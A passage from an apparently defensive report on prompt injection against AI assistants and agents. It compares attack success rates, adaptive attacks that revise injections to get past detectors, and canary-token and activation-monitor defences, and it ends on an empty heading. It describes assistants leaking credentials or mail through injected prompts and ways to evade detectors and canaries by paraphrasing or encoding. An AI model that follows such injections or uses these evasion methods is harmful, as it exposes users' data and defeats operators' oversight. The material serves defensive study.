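Every reported figure is lower than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.7 the difference means little because the single-attempt rate is rounded. A true rate of 0.05% would give 4.9% after 100 attempts. For Opus 4.5 the formula's prediction is far too high at 100 attempts. Some scenarios were probably much harder to breach than others, and anything the attackers learned didn't offset that difficulty.

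An average bypass rate of 0.1% also does not rule out a single text that succeeds far more often. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving the company's coding assistant a malicious prompt. The assistant leaked the targeted credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt came from the user, so this was a direct injection, and Anthropic acknowledges that its defences in the model look for departures from what the user wants.

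The Opus 4.7 figures don't show what a classifier contributes. Anthropic presents them as evidence for a group of defences, including system prompts, classifiers, probes and changes to training, but doesn't specify which defences were active in the test.

Tests with and without safeguards are more informative. When Opus 4.5 controlled a web browser, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The attacker was adaptive and had 100 attempts in each environment. The rate is a share of all attempts, so it doesn't show how many environments were breached. A rate of 1.4% means an average of 1.4 successes per environment, which could be concentrated in a few environments or spread across nearly all of them.

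For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the share breached by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%, a cut of about a quarter, compared with more than four fifths in the browser test. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a safeguard can easily look better when a researcher counts individual attacks than when an attacker can keep trying. The setting also matters. VentureBeat notes that in a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed even without safeguards.

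Opus 5, from July 2026, has much lower rates. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The lowest rate for a model from another company was 16.5%. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% on similar scenarios and higher on different ones.

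The tests behind these results probably differ in difficulty from the one used for Opus 4.7. That model had a rate of 5% to 6% after 100 attempts, while the newer Opus 4.8 had about the same rate after only 15. Schneier agrees that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but says nobody can prevent prompt injection in general.

### Detectors against attackers who revise

An adaptive attacker revises an attack in response to what the defence does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks. Four were detectors: ProtectAI's classifier, PIGuard, Prompt Guard 2 and Google's Model Armor.

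The detector tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. A language model proposed injections, received the detector's score and verdict along with the agent's response, and then proposed new injections. The search allowed up to 800 queries per scenario and counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task at least once. The result is therefore an end-to-end success rate within 800 queries.

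The table covers agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Fixed attack" is a standard AgentDojo injection. The median query count covers queries up to the first success and excludes scenarios where the search failed. The last column is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Detector | Fixed attack | Revised attacks | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
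| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The other rows need to be compared with the row without a detector. Prompt Guard 2 lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 94% and made the attacker use a few more queries. The 94% isn't an evasion rate, since the undefended agent might have ignored some of the texts that got past the detector. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a detector, while revised attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios with or without Prompt Guard 2.

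PIGuard did better, with rates of 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% on GPT-5 Mini. But the Gemini agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without a detector, which fits the frequent false alarms Liu found on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even their modest resistance if an operator tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants didn't know whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The contestants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, covering several kinds of defence. At least one contestant succeeded in every one of these scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

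Most individual submissions failed. In the challenge with Prompt Guard 2, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model behind the agent. For five of the six models, this was higher than the rate without the detector. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, but the people who submitted attacks with and without it may have differed in skill, or contestants may have reused attacks that had worked elsewhere. Rates per submission from an open contest are therefore weak evidence about what a detector adds, although the contest shows that people can get past Prompt Guard 2.

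Known-answer detection did no better, although *DataSentinel*, which uses it, had done well in its developers' tests. Nasr and colleagues trained a model by trial and error to attack *DataSentinel* on two tasks from the original study, spam detection and sentiment analysis. The attacking model had to evade the detector and make the target model do one task instead of the other. It evaded detection in every case, and the target model performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence.

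The successful attack redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it, which is close to the kind of attack that *DataSentinel* excludes from its claim. The attacker also had the advantage of a score based on the detection model's probability of repeating the secret, which an outsider would not normally see.

### First attempts and revised attacks in BrowseSafe++

*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) measures first attempts and revised attacks on the same tasks. Most of its injections come from real websites that a commercial browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers placed each injection in a rewritten copy of its page and gave an agent an ordinary task on that copy. If the attack failed, a program reviewed the agent's behaviour and language models revised the injection, up to a total of 64 attempts.

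Without a detector, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of 1,024 tasks, depending on which of seven models controlled the agent. After revision, the rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% for the other five. The researchers did not run adaptive attacks on the newest models in their study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

They repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of it. They had trained the detector on other pages from the benchmark, which should have given it an advantage. The table compares the measured success rates with those the repeated-attempt formula predicts from the first attempt.

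| | First attempt | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, measured | 4.0% | 78.9% | 93.6% |
| No detector, formula | – | 27.9% | 92.7% |
| Detector, measured | 1.4% | 60.4% | 84.2% |
| Detector, formula | – | 10.4% | 58.6% |

Here the formula's predictions are mostly far too low, the opposite of the pattern for Claude. The attacker learned from each failure, so later attempts were much better than the first. The prediction for 64 attempts without a detector is close, probably only because rapid early learning and a remainder of very hard tasks happened to cancel out. Predicting the outcome of a long campaign from a first-attempt rate, even roughly, requires knowing what the attacker learns and how much the targets vary.

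How much the detector appears to help depends heavily on the number of attempts. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections and cut first-attempt success by about two thirds, but it cut success within 64 attempts by only a tenth. It raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, with failures counted as 64. The detector helped more when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, lowering the success rate from 82% to 67%. When the attacker only wanted to alter the answer, the success rate with the detector was 91%.

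However, the detector also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

The results also show why multiplying separate rates is risky. The detector missed 5.5% of the original injections, and 4.0% of the original injections succeeded without the detector. If evading the detector and succeeding were independent, about 0.2% of attacks would have succeeded with the detector in place, but the measured rate was 1.4%, or 14 tasks.

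One explanation is that the evading injections were unusually effective. Another is that blocking a page can itself achieve the goal of an attacker who wants to disrupt the task. The researchers found 14 attacks that succeeded on blocked pages over the whole run. They don't report how many were first attempts, but if all were, they would account for the entire 1.4%.

### How much feedback a real attacker gets

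The attackers in these studies had far more information than a stranger who sends an office worker a calendar invitation. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detector's score after every query. Hackett and colleagues had scores from all but one of their detectors and assumed unlimited queries. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker could examine the agent's whole run and reset the agent after each failure.

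The stranger may learn only whether any stolen mail arrives. If none does, he or she may not know whether the detector flagged the invitation, the model ignored it, or the office worker never asked about that day. Another attempt requires another invitation, which the office worker or her company may notice.

An outside attacker can still test an attack in advance. Anyone can download several of the detectors in these studies and try texts against them in private, but this shows only whether a text evades that detector. An attacker can also subscribe to many commercial assistants under their own name. Testing on the same assistant the target company uses can show whether the whole attack works, although the attacker still doesn't know how the company has configured it.

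Keeping a detector private may not help much. Hackett and colleagues tested whether scores from a public detector could guide word changes in attacks on a commercial detector that returns only a label. Without those scores, every method already had an evasion rate above 60%. Using them raised the rate for seven of the eight methods, by up to 10 percentage points.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous resources. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, and the team wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their 90% rates are therefore not a forecast of how many real attacks will succeed. Operators may find the number of queries more useful. The median number before a first success against the four detectors was between 21 and 93, depending on the detector and the model. A limit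 of several hundred attempts would therefore do little to stop these attacks, but a company that investigated after the first few flags could stop many of them early.

Real attackers don't yet seem to put in this much effort. About 96% of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* are explicit commands, and few of them work on current models as written. The collection probably overstates how crude real attacks are, because the researchers found candidate pages with a classifier and a list of text patterns, so it excludes injections that evade both.

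An attacker with many targets doesn't need feedback. If a text works on 0.1% of assistants and the attacker sends it to 10,000, the expected number of successes is 10. That average holds whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the assistants use the same model and detector, the outcomes will tend to cluster, so one campaign may fail almost everywhere and the next may succeed against hundreds of users.

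## How a canary token reveals a leak

Some injections will get past a classifier and succeed against the model. A canary token can still reveal the resulting leak, because the defender searches for the planted string rather than for signs of an attack. The search looks for an exact match, so it needs no score or threshold.

A honeytoken, by contrast, triggers an alarm when someone opens or uses it, though the same object can be both. The decoy password in the office worker's mailbox is a canary token if a program searches outgoing email for it, and a honeytoken if the login service raises an alarm when someone tries it. Product names often don't reflect this distinction. For example, many of the "Canarytokens" from the security company Thinkst are honeytokens in this sense.

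Several related techniques also rely on planting something recognisable.

| Technique | What the defender plants | What gives the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Canary token | A unique string in private data | The string appears somewhere else |
| Honeytoken | A decoy with no legitimate use | Someone opens or uses the decoy |
| Canary trap | A different version of a document for each suspect | The leaked version matches one suspect's copy |
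| Watermark | A hidden pattern in a text or image | A detector finds the pattern, which shows the source |
| Benchmark marker | A published string in test data | A developer's filter finds it, or a model can recite it |
| Known-answer detection | A secret that a model must repeat | The secret is missing |

A defender can combine a canary token with a canary trap by planting a different string in each database, so that a leaked string also shows which database it came from.

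*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark a company's documents to show when someone has submitted one to an AI service. Raz and colleagues call this the inverse of watermarking AI-generated text, which shows that a model wrote the text.

Benchmark markers have to be public. *Reasons to care about canary strings* explains that the creators of the BIG-bench test collection included a unique string so that developers could filter the tests out of their training data. Researchers can also check whether a model can reproduce the string, which *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes as a way to detect contamination. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses "canary" differently, to mean a string that auditors insert into one entry of a sensitive dataset to measure how much a system leaks.

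Known-answer detection reverses the canary test by raising an alarm when a string is missing from the model's reply, rather than when it appears. An empty reply therefore passes a canary check but fails a known-answer check. The open-source scanner Vigil supports both tests. According to Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, an optional setting instructs the model to include the string in every reply, so a missing string suggests that something has diverted the model from its task.

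### Origins

Tom Clancy coined the term "canary trap" in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*. In the novel, each numbered copy of a secret paper has its own combination of summary paragraphs, which are lurid so that reporters will quote them word for word. Intelligence agencies were already using the method, and MI5 called it a barium meal test.

In a February 2003 message to a computer security mailing list, Augusto Paes de Barros introduced the word "honeytokens" for information that should never be moving across a network. Spitzner forwarded the message to a second list the same day (*HoneyTokens*, 2003). Some companies had taken weeks or months to notice that thieves had copied social security or credit card numbers. In April, Spitzner proposed planting fake numbers in databases and watching the network for them (*Honeytokens and detection*, 2003).

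*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied the idea to passwords. A website normally stores a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file can still guess passwords until one produces a matching hash. Juels and Rivest suggested storing several false passwords, called honeywords, with each real one. A separate server, the honeychecker, records which password is real and raises an alarm if someone logs in with a honeyword. If an account had 19 honeywords and the thief couldn't tell them from the real password, a random choice would set off the alarm 95% of the time.

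Thinkst's free Canarytokens service later let anyone create a honeytoken without running a server or opening an account, as *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* describes. In *What is a canary token or honeytoken*, Tracebit, which sells such decoys, credits Thinkst's project with popularising the name "canary token".

### A random string in the system prompt

The simplest way to use a canary with a language model is to put it in the system prompt and search the model's replies for it. Munirathinam credits Rebuff, an open-source tool from 2023, with popularising this technique.

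In *Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023), a function adds a random string to the front of the prompt template and returns both the marked template and the string. The application then sends the marked prompt to the model. A second function takes the user's message, the model's reply and the string, and reports whether the string has leaked. The string is unrelated to the application's task, so an ordinary answer would not normally include it.

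LangChain, which makes software for building language-model applications, documents an example in which the canary is eight hexadecimal digits. In response to a test message requesting the canary, the model puts it in a database query, and the check reports a leak. Vigil works similarly, but its canaries are 16 characters long by default, and it surrounds them with distinctive punctuation.

Checking a response for the canary token can prevent a leak only if it happens before the user sees the response. Many chatbots display words as the model generates them, so a check at the end would detect the leak only after the user had read it.

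Rebuff also stores an embedding of the message that caused the leak so that it can recognise similar messages later. This is sensible when the alarm is real, but after a false alarm, Rebuff might start flagging harmless messages that resemble the stored one.

Vigil's developer calls it experimental, and Rebuff's owner archived the project on 16 May 2025, according to Cankurt's review, *Rebuff*. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) found both tools' canary checks ineffective against attempts to extract a system prompt.

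### A marked record and a scan of outgoing data

The calendar attack is meant to steal the office worker's mail, so a canary in the system prompt probably wouldn't reveal it. To detect the theft, the defender has to put a canary in the mail itself.

The defender generates a random string, records it in a register with a label for its intended location, and places it there. The location might be a message in a mailbox, a row in a customer database or a file in a document store. A program then checks everything that leaves the system for registered strings and reports the label of any match.

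"Everything that leaves" covers more than email and replies. Grith's *Canary detection*, the documentation for an agent-monitoring product, lists web addresses, network connections, commands and the names of files being written, any of which could hide stolen data. Grith raises an alarm only when the string appears in one of the agent's outgoing calls, not when the agent reads a marked file. This avoids alarms during the agent's normal work, but the agent already has the data when the alarm comes.

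The same design works for systems that retrieve passages from a collection of documents and add them to the model's input. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) introduces CanaryRAG, which places random, meaningless tokens in the retrieved passages. The model doesn't need these tokens to answer a question, but it may copy them if an attacker gets it to reproduce a passage, so a token in the output reveals the attack. The paper compares the tokens to stack canaries, which are values in a program's memory that normal operation never changes, so any change to them reveals an attack.

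A scan of outgoing data can't help once a thief has the documents on another machine. Raz and colleagues therefore put the check at the AI service to which a thief might upload stolen files for analysis. They hide an identifier in the text of each document, for example through invisible characters or the choice of words. Before the model processes a document, a filter at the service looks for the identifier and verifies it cryptographically, so ordinary text has practically no chance of passing as a marked document. This works only if the AI service runs the filter. A thief could use a service that doesn't, or run a model on their own computer.

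### A decoy that raises an alarm when used

When someone uses a decoy credential or link, the service that receives the login attempt or request raises the alarm, so the defender doesn't have to watch the route by which data leaves.

Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003) describes planting a fake email to a finance director that contains a login for a financial database. The server named in the email is a decoy, so anyone who uses the login there has probably read the director's mail. If the defender plants a different login in each executive's mailbox, they can tell whose mail the thief has read.

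A decoy link can reveal a leak even if the thief never opens a web page. Before a computer connects to a named server, it normally looks up the server's address in the domain name system. Thinkst Canary's *What are Canarytokens?* describes a token that consists of a unique domain name and raises an alarm as soon as someone looks it up.

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an intrusion that a decoy exposed. In April 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in an automated workflow on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and stole secrets that included decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service. The attacker ran TruffleHog, a program that finds credentials and tests whether they work, and its test of a decoy key triggered an immediate alert. The company had planted separate keys for individual repositories, so the alert also revealed where the attacker had got in. Grafana Labs reports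 that it contained the intrusion within minutes and found no exposure of customer data. No language model was involved, but a decoy key stolen through prompt injection of an assistant should trigger the same alert when the thief tests it.

The decoy has to look real. TruffleHog recognises Thinkst's free decoy keys without contacting Amazon, so they would not have raised the alarm at Grafana Labs, which was using the paid version. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) compared 32 decoys made from generic templates with 32 that included details such as a company's domain and service names. Simulated scanners had an average detection probability of 39% for the generic decoys and 13% for the tailored ones. Weinberg designed the scanners to look for generic wording and missing company details, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about real attackers.

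### The chance of an accidental match

A random string could in principle appear somewhere by coincidence. If the string has *b* random bits and the program compares it with the text at *N* positions, the chance of at least one accidental match is at most

*N* / 2^*b*

Each hexadecimal digit carries four bits, so 16 random digits give 64 bits and about 1.8 × 10^19 possible strings. Searching 10^13 positions, or roughly ten terabytes of plain text, gives a chance of

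10^13 / (1.8 × 10^19) ≈ 5.4 × 10^−7

or about 5 in 10 million. This limit holds for any text whose author had no access to the canary, even if the text is full of other hexadecimal codes. Each additional canary adds the same chance, so a search for 10,000 of them would have at most a 0.5% chance of an accidental match.

The eight-digit canary in LangChain's example has only 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. In 10^13 positions of random hexadecimal digits, it would turn up by chance about 2,300 times. But Rebuff searches only the model's reply, and the chance of an accidental match in a 2,300-character reply is at most 5 in 10 million. A short string is good enough for checking one reply, but not for searching all of a company's traffic.

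The calculation fails if the string isn't random. A developer who copied the sample canary from a tool's documentation would get a false match whenever someone quoted that page. Decoys in a fixed format can also match real data. A US social security number has only nine digits, and the government has issued hundreds of millions of them, so an invented one could easily belong to a real person. Spitzner hoped that the tax authority and credit card companies would distribute numbers known to be unused.

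### Where false alarms come from

Nearly all false alarms involve a true match. The program has found the right string, but it got there for a harmless reason.

Backups copy the marked record along with everything else, so an outgoing scan that covers the connection to the backup service may raise an alarm every night. A search index also copies text from the documents it covers, so the canary can appear in the index or in search results.

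An agent may have good reason to handle the marked record. If the office worker asks her assistant to forward all of last month's mail to a colleague, the assistant will send the canary too. Decoys that raise an alarm when opened are even more prone to false alarms. One of Symantec's examples is a fake hospital record for a patient called John F. Kennedy, which no employee should have reason to open. An agent checking every record for missing dates of birth would open it even though nobody was snooping.

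Quoting the token harmlessly can also set off an alarm. Someone who notices the odd string in a document may ask the assistant what it is, and the answer will probably repeat it. An employee who emails the string to the security team to report it may set off the alarm again.

Employees and internal software can also set off decoys. Several employees at Grafana Labs did so while looking around, before the company had announced that it was using decoys. Announcing them reduces such alarms but may warn an attacker who works at the company. In *Honeytoken alerts FP*, a post on a Microsoft forum, an administrator complained that decoy accounts had begun to raise alarms for directory lookups as well as attempted logins, so vulnerability scanners and ordinary management tools were setting them off.

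These errors can outnumber the real alarms. If a company had one real theft a year and one false alarm a month, 12 of its 13 alarms would be false. Excluding a known cause, such as the backup, usually solves the problem, but it can also hide an attack. For example, companies use TruffleHog to look for their own exposed credentials, and this sets off decoy keys. Thinkst Canary's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that Thinkst labels alerts that look like TruffleHog scans and lets customers ignore similar ones in future. The attacker at Grafana Labs was also running TruffleHog, so a company that ignored such alerts might have missed the intrusion.

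### What an alarm proves

If the string is random and secret, an alarm is very strong evidence that it leaked from somewhere the defender put it. Those places include the register of canaries, so a leak of the register could also trigger an alarm.

The alarm doesn't identify who moved the string. When the marked email leaves the office worker's mailbox, the passage in the calendar may be the cause, but she may also have asked for it to be sent, the assistant may have misunderstood her, or a thief may have logged in with her password. An alarm from a decoy login includes the network address of whoever used it, but Grafana Labs warns that attackers can hide their real address behind a VPN, a service that relays their traffic.

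An alarm isn't proof of prompt injection. Munirathinam's prompt-shield can add decoy tools to an agent's list, with names that suggest administrator access. Munirathinam argues that any call to one confirms an indirect injection, with 100% precision, because no harmless request would lead to such a call. That seems too strong, because a model can call the wrong tool by mistake, and a user who types a direct injection could cause the same call.

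A single canary string doesn't show whether the thief took one email or the whole mailbox. Putting a different canary in each folder would give a better idea of how much was taken, since each one that turns up shows that something from its folder has leaked. The alarm on a decoy credential gives the time someone used it, not the time it was stolen.

To find out what happened, an investigator needs the records that David C recommends keeping, including the model's full input and its tool calls. In the office worker's case, these would show whether she had asked the assistant to send any mail and what else it had read before sending the email. If she had only asked about her day, and the stranger's invitation contained instructions to send her mail to the address in the outgoing email, injection would be by far the most likely explanation.

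## Which leaks canary tokens catch and miss

An alarm from a random, secret canary is strong evidence of a leak, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked. Data can leak without the canary, in a form that a search won't match, or through a channel that nobody monitors.

### Four conditions for a catch

A canary token stops a theft only if the stolen portion includes the canary, the string survives in a recognisable form, a program watches the route by which it leaves, and the alarm comes early enough for someone to act. The chance of a catch is a product of conditional probabilities:

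P(catch) = P(included) × P(survives | included) × P(watched | included and survives) × P(in time | the other three)

Suppose the office worker's mailbox contains one marked message. The numbers here are invented for illustration. An injection has an 80% chance of taking that message along with others. If it does, there is a 90% chance that the assistant copies the string unchanged. There is then a 70% chance that the copy leaves by a route the company scans, and a 50% chance that the scan happens before the data has gone:

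0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.252

The canary prevents about 25% of such thefts and detects another 25% afterwards. The company never learns of the other half. Scanning every message before it leaves would raise the share prevented to about 50%, while ensuring that the string always survives would raise it only to 28%.

Multiplying four separately measured rates can give the wrong catch rate, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. If half of all thieves copy text verbatim into email that the company scans, and the other half encode it and use a route that nobody scans, then verbatim copying and scanning each occur in 50% of thefts. Multiplying those two rates gives 25%, but the canary catches 50% of the thefts.

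Watching for a canary in more places doesn't always help. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked a canary through 950 runs of agents built on five language models. Wang recorded whether the string reached an agent's context, whether it persisted there, whether one agent relayed it to another, and whether an agent finally acted on it. The string reached the context in every run, and the models differed only in what happened next. An alarm set to go off when the string entered the context would therefore have gone off in every run, whether or not the attack got any further.

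### Leaks that fail a condition

Canary tokens can miss a paraphrased system prompt. If an attacker gets a chatbot to explain its instructions in its own words, the reply can reveal everything of value without including the canary, since a random string has no meaning to paraphrase. A search for approximate matches might find a slightly damaged canary, but not a missing one.

A small theft from a large database usually fails the first condition. If *c* of a table's *N* rows are canaries and a thief takes *n* rows at random, the chance of taking at least one canary is approximately

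1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*c*

For a table of 10,000 rows with ten canaries, this gives:

| Rows stolen | Chance of taking a canary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

Canaries are therefore much better at revealing bulk theft than the theft of one record. A thief who wants a particular customer's details isn't choosing rows at random, so the chance of detection is zero unless that customer's row contains a canary. The company could put a different canary in every real row, which would reveal the theft of a whole row but not of a single phone number. Every legitimate use of a record would then move a canary too.

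A canary check misses data that leaves in a tool call if the company scans only the assistant's replies. Rebuff's check, for example, would miss an office worker's stolen mail sent out in an email. Scanning outgoing tool calls could find the canary if the assistant hadn't altered it.

If the stranger's invitation instead told the assistant to pay an invoice, the attacker would supply the account number and the amount. No private data would have to leave, so even perfect monitoring of every route out would produce no alarm. A canary token could reveal this attack only if the assistant happened to use it while making the payment.

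### When the model leaves out the canary

Even a verbatim leak of the system prompt can omit the canary. Gakh and Bahsi tested this in 2025 with an OpenAI GPT-3.5-turbo assistant that answered questions about stored documents. They assembled 1,000 harmless prompts and 11,000 that got the assistant to reveal its instructions, 1,000 for each of 11 types of attack. They kept only attacks that worked reliably, so when the canary check didn't flag an attack, it had normally missed a leak.

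Vigil's canary check caught none of the attacks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of any type. The model repeated its instructions without the canary in front of them, and the researchers suspect that it didn't treat the canary as part of those instructions. Placing the canary between two sentences of the prompt made no difference for Vigil and very little for Rebuff. After trying some prompts by hand, the researchers concluded that the punctuation around Vigil's canary resembles code comment markers, and that the model tends to skip comments.

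Their remedy is to add a sentence to the system prompt that calls the canary a secret and tells the model to include it only if someone asks for the model's instructions. With this sentence, Rebuff's check caught 72% of attacks overall, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the type of attack.

The improvement is large, but the canary no longer just detects whether a piece of text has leaked. The new check depends on the model following an instruction about the canary while an attacker is manipulating it. Other models might follow that instruction more or less often. GPT-3.5-turbo was already an easy target in 2025, whereas only about 2% of the same attacks worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

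A more direct method is to search each reply for passages of the system prompt itself. Gakh and Bahsi point out that this works even when the model leaves out the canary, although it takes more computation. Neither method is reliable if the model leaks its instructions in encoded form or with the words rearranged.

They also compared each tool as a whole with LLM Guard, which has no canary check.

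| Tool | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with the improved canary check | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% |

Rebuff's result also depends on a repair to its LLM judge, so the released version would do worse. Vigil's canary did not contribute to its result. LLM Guard and Vigil ran the same ProtectAI classifier, but LLM Guard flagged every prompt the classifier flagged. Vigil also required the prompt to match a stored attack, unless one of its pattern rules had already flagged it. This probably explains why Vigil raised no false alarms but missed more attacks than LLM Guard.

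The researchers recommend Vigil where false alarms would cause serious problems and Rebuff for average needs. That advice should probably be limited to the kind of attack they tested, since all 11,000 attacks were direct requests for the system prompt. They also tuned several thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison. In Liu's tests, the same ProtectAI classifier missed nearly all of AgentDojo's injections when its threshold was set to limit false alarms to 1%.

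### Credentials in an agent's context

Canary tokens work better for detecting stolen passwords than stolen system prompts, because a thief needs every character of a password. However, the thief can still have the model encode the password in its output. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a prototype for agents that have credentials in the same context as web pages and email. It combines planted credentials, text matching on replies, a monitor on the model's activations, and a running score for slow leaks.

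To make the decoys realistic, a program learns which characters tend to follow which in real credentials of each format, then generates new ones. It adds random noise to these statistics to limit how much the decoys can reveal about any one real credential. If the context shows *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

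where β is the share of leaked decoys that the text search misses. With one real key, nine decoys and a β of 1%, the chance is 89%. But an attacker who can tell which key the agent's tools actually use will take that one, and the chance then falls to zero. In the prototype, the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials separately, and the model sees only decoys.

The activation monitor tries to detect access to a credential before the model has written anything. A token in this kind of model can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations at the password itself contain no trace of a request that comes after it. The monitor therefore reads the activations at the end of the prompt, in the last quarter of the model's layers. For each layer it calculates how far they are from those of harmless prompts:

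*d* = √( Σ (*z*_i − μ_i)² / σ_i² )

Here *z*_i is one component of the activation vector, and μ_i and σ_i² are its mean and variance over the harmless prompts. A small neural network turns the distances into a verdict. Encoding the password in the reply can hide it from a text search, but it can't evade the monitor in the same way, because the monitor doesn't read the reply.

Chauhan and Revankar tested the prototype on attacks from four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo and BIPIA, and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

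| Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching on canaries | 30% | 0% |
| Prototype without the activation monitor | 71% | 0.8% |
| Activation monitor alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

Text matching had no false alarms but missed most attacks. The activation monitor contributed the most, and adding the other parts raised detection by only 6 points. The jump from 30% to 71% without the activation monitor is harder to explain. Each attack lasted a single turn, so the running score should have contributed little. Perhaps the prototype's decoys and calibrated threshold worked better than the plain text matching in the first row.

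The running score is meant for an attacker who extracts a password a few characters at a time. After each turn, a trained model compares the agent's reply with the real secret context and 16 alternatives. If it gives the real one a probability *p*, the turn adds

log₂(17*p*)

bits to the score. A reply unrelated to the secret gives *p* = 1/17 and adds nothing. The most one turn can add is log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so reaching the budget of 10 bits takes at least three turns.

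The researchers tested the running score on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, four to eight of which contained leaks. It caught 90% of the conversations, at the ninth turn on average, while a plain honeytoken check caught 6%. It mostly missed conversations in which the leaks came early and stopped before the score reached its limit. An attacker could also reset the score by starting a new conversation. The researchers call these results preliminary because they wrote the conversations themselves.

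The prototype also doesn't cover the route used in the running example, because it doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. These are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as an email's recipient and body. Chauhan and Revankar call this a "severe structural blind spot", because agents often use credentials this way. They recommend applying the canary search and the leakage score to the arguments before the agent makes the call. Until someone tests that, the 94% applies only to leaks in the agent's replies.

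### Marks that survive copying

The hidden marks that Raz and colleagues put in documents have to survive any changes made to a file between its theft and its upload to an AI service. The researchers tested two versions on 100 documents each. One adds three layers of invisible marks to an existing document by replacing or inserting characters. The other has a small language model write a decoy document whose word choice encodes an identifier, then adds two of the invisible layers. A document counted as recovered if at least one layer survived.

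| What happened to the text | Existing document, marked | Generated decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and reflowing | 100% | 99% |
| Routine clean-up by a website or service | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden marks | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

Only the wording of the generated decoys survived deliberate removal, because deleting odd characters leaves the words intact. Paraphrasing changes the words, so it destroyed every mark. This resembles the case of the paraphrased system prompt, except that here the thief must rewrite each document before the AI service receives it.

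Adding the third invisible layer to the generated decoys cut recovery after deliberate removal from 97% to 0%. That layer replaces ordinary spaces, so removing the replacements ran words together, and the decoder could no longer reconstruct the original choice of words. Repeating the same mark within a document wouldn't help against clean-up of the whole text, because such clean-up nearly always destroyed all copies or none. Repetition might help if a thief pasted only part of the document.

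No decoder produced a verified match in 800 trials on unmarked documents. Checking for the invisible marks took less than a millisecond per document, compared with nearly 0.2 seconds for the mark in the wording.

The researchers also ran ransomware that relies on a language model to choose files and write its code. They gave it a simulated file store with 288 files, two of which were marked, and put their filter in front of the model. Without the filter, the ransomware completed its attack in about three minutes. In two runs with the filter, it found a mark after 63 and 113 seconds and blocked all further requests to the model, and the ransomware encrypted no files.

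All four conditions held in this test, partly by design. The ransomware selected ten files by name, and the researchers had given their decoys names that suggested passwords or cryptocurrency. Ten files chosen at random would have included a marked one only about 7% of the time. The ransomware also submitted the text unaltered to the one model whose input the researchers were watching.

### A planted key at Grafana Labs

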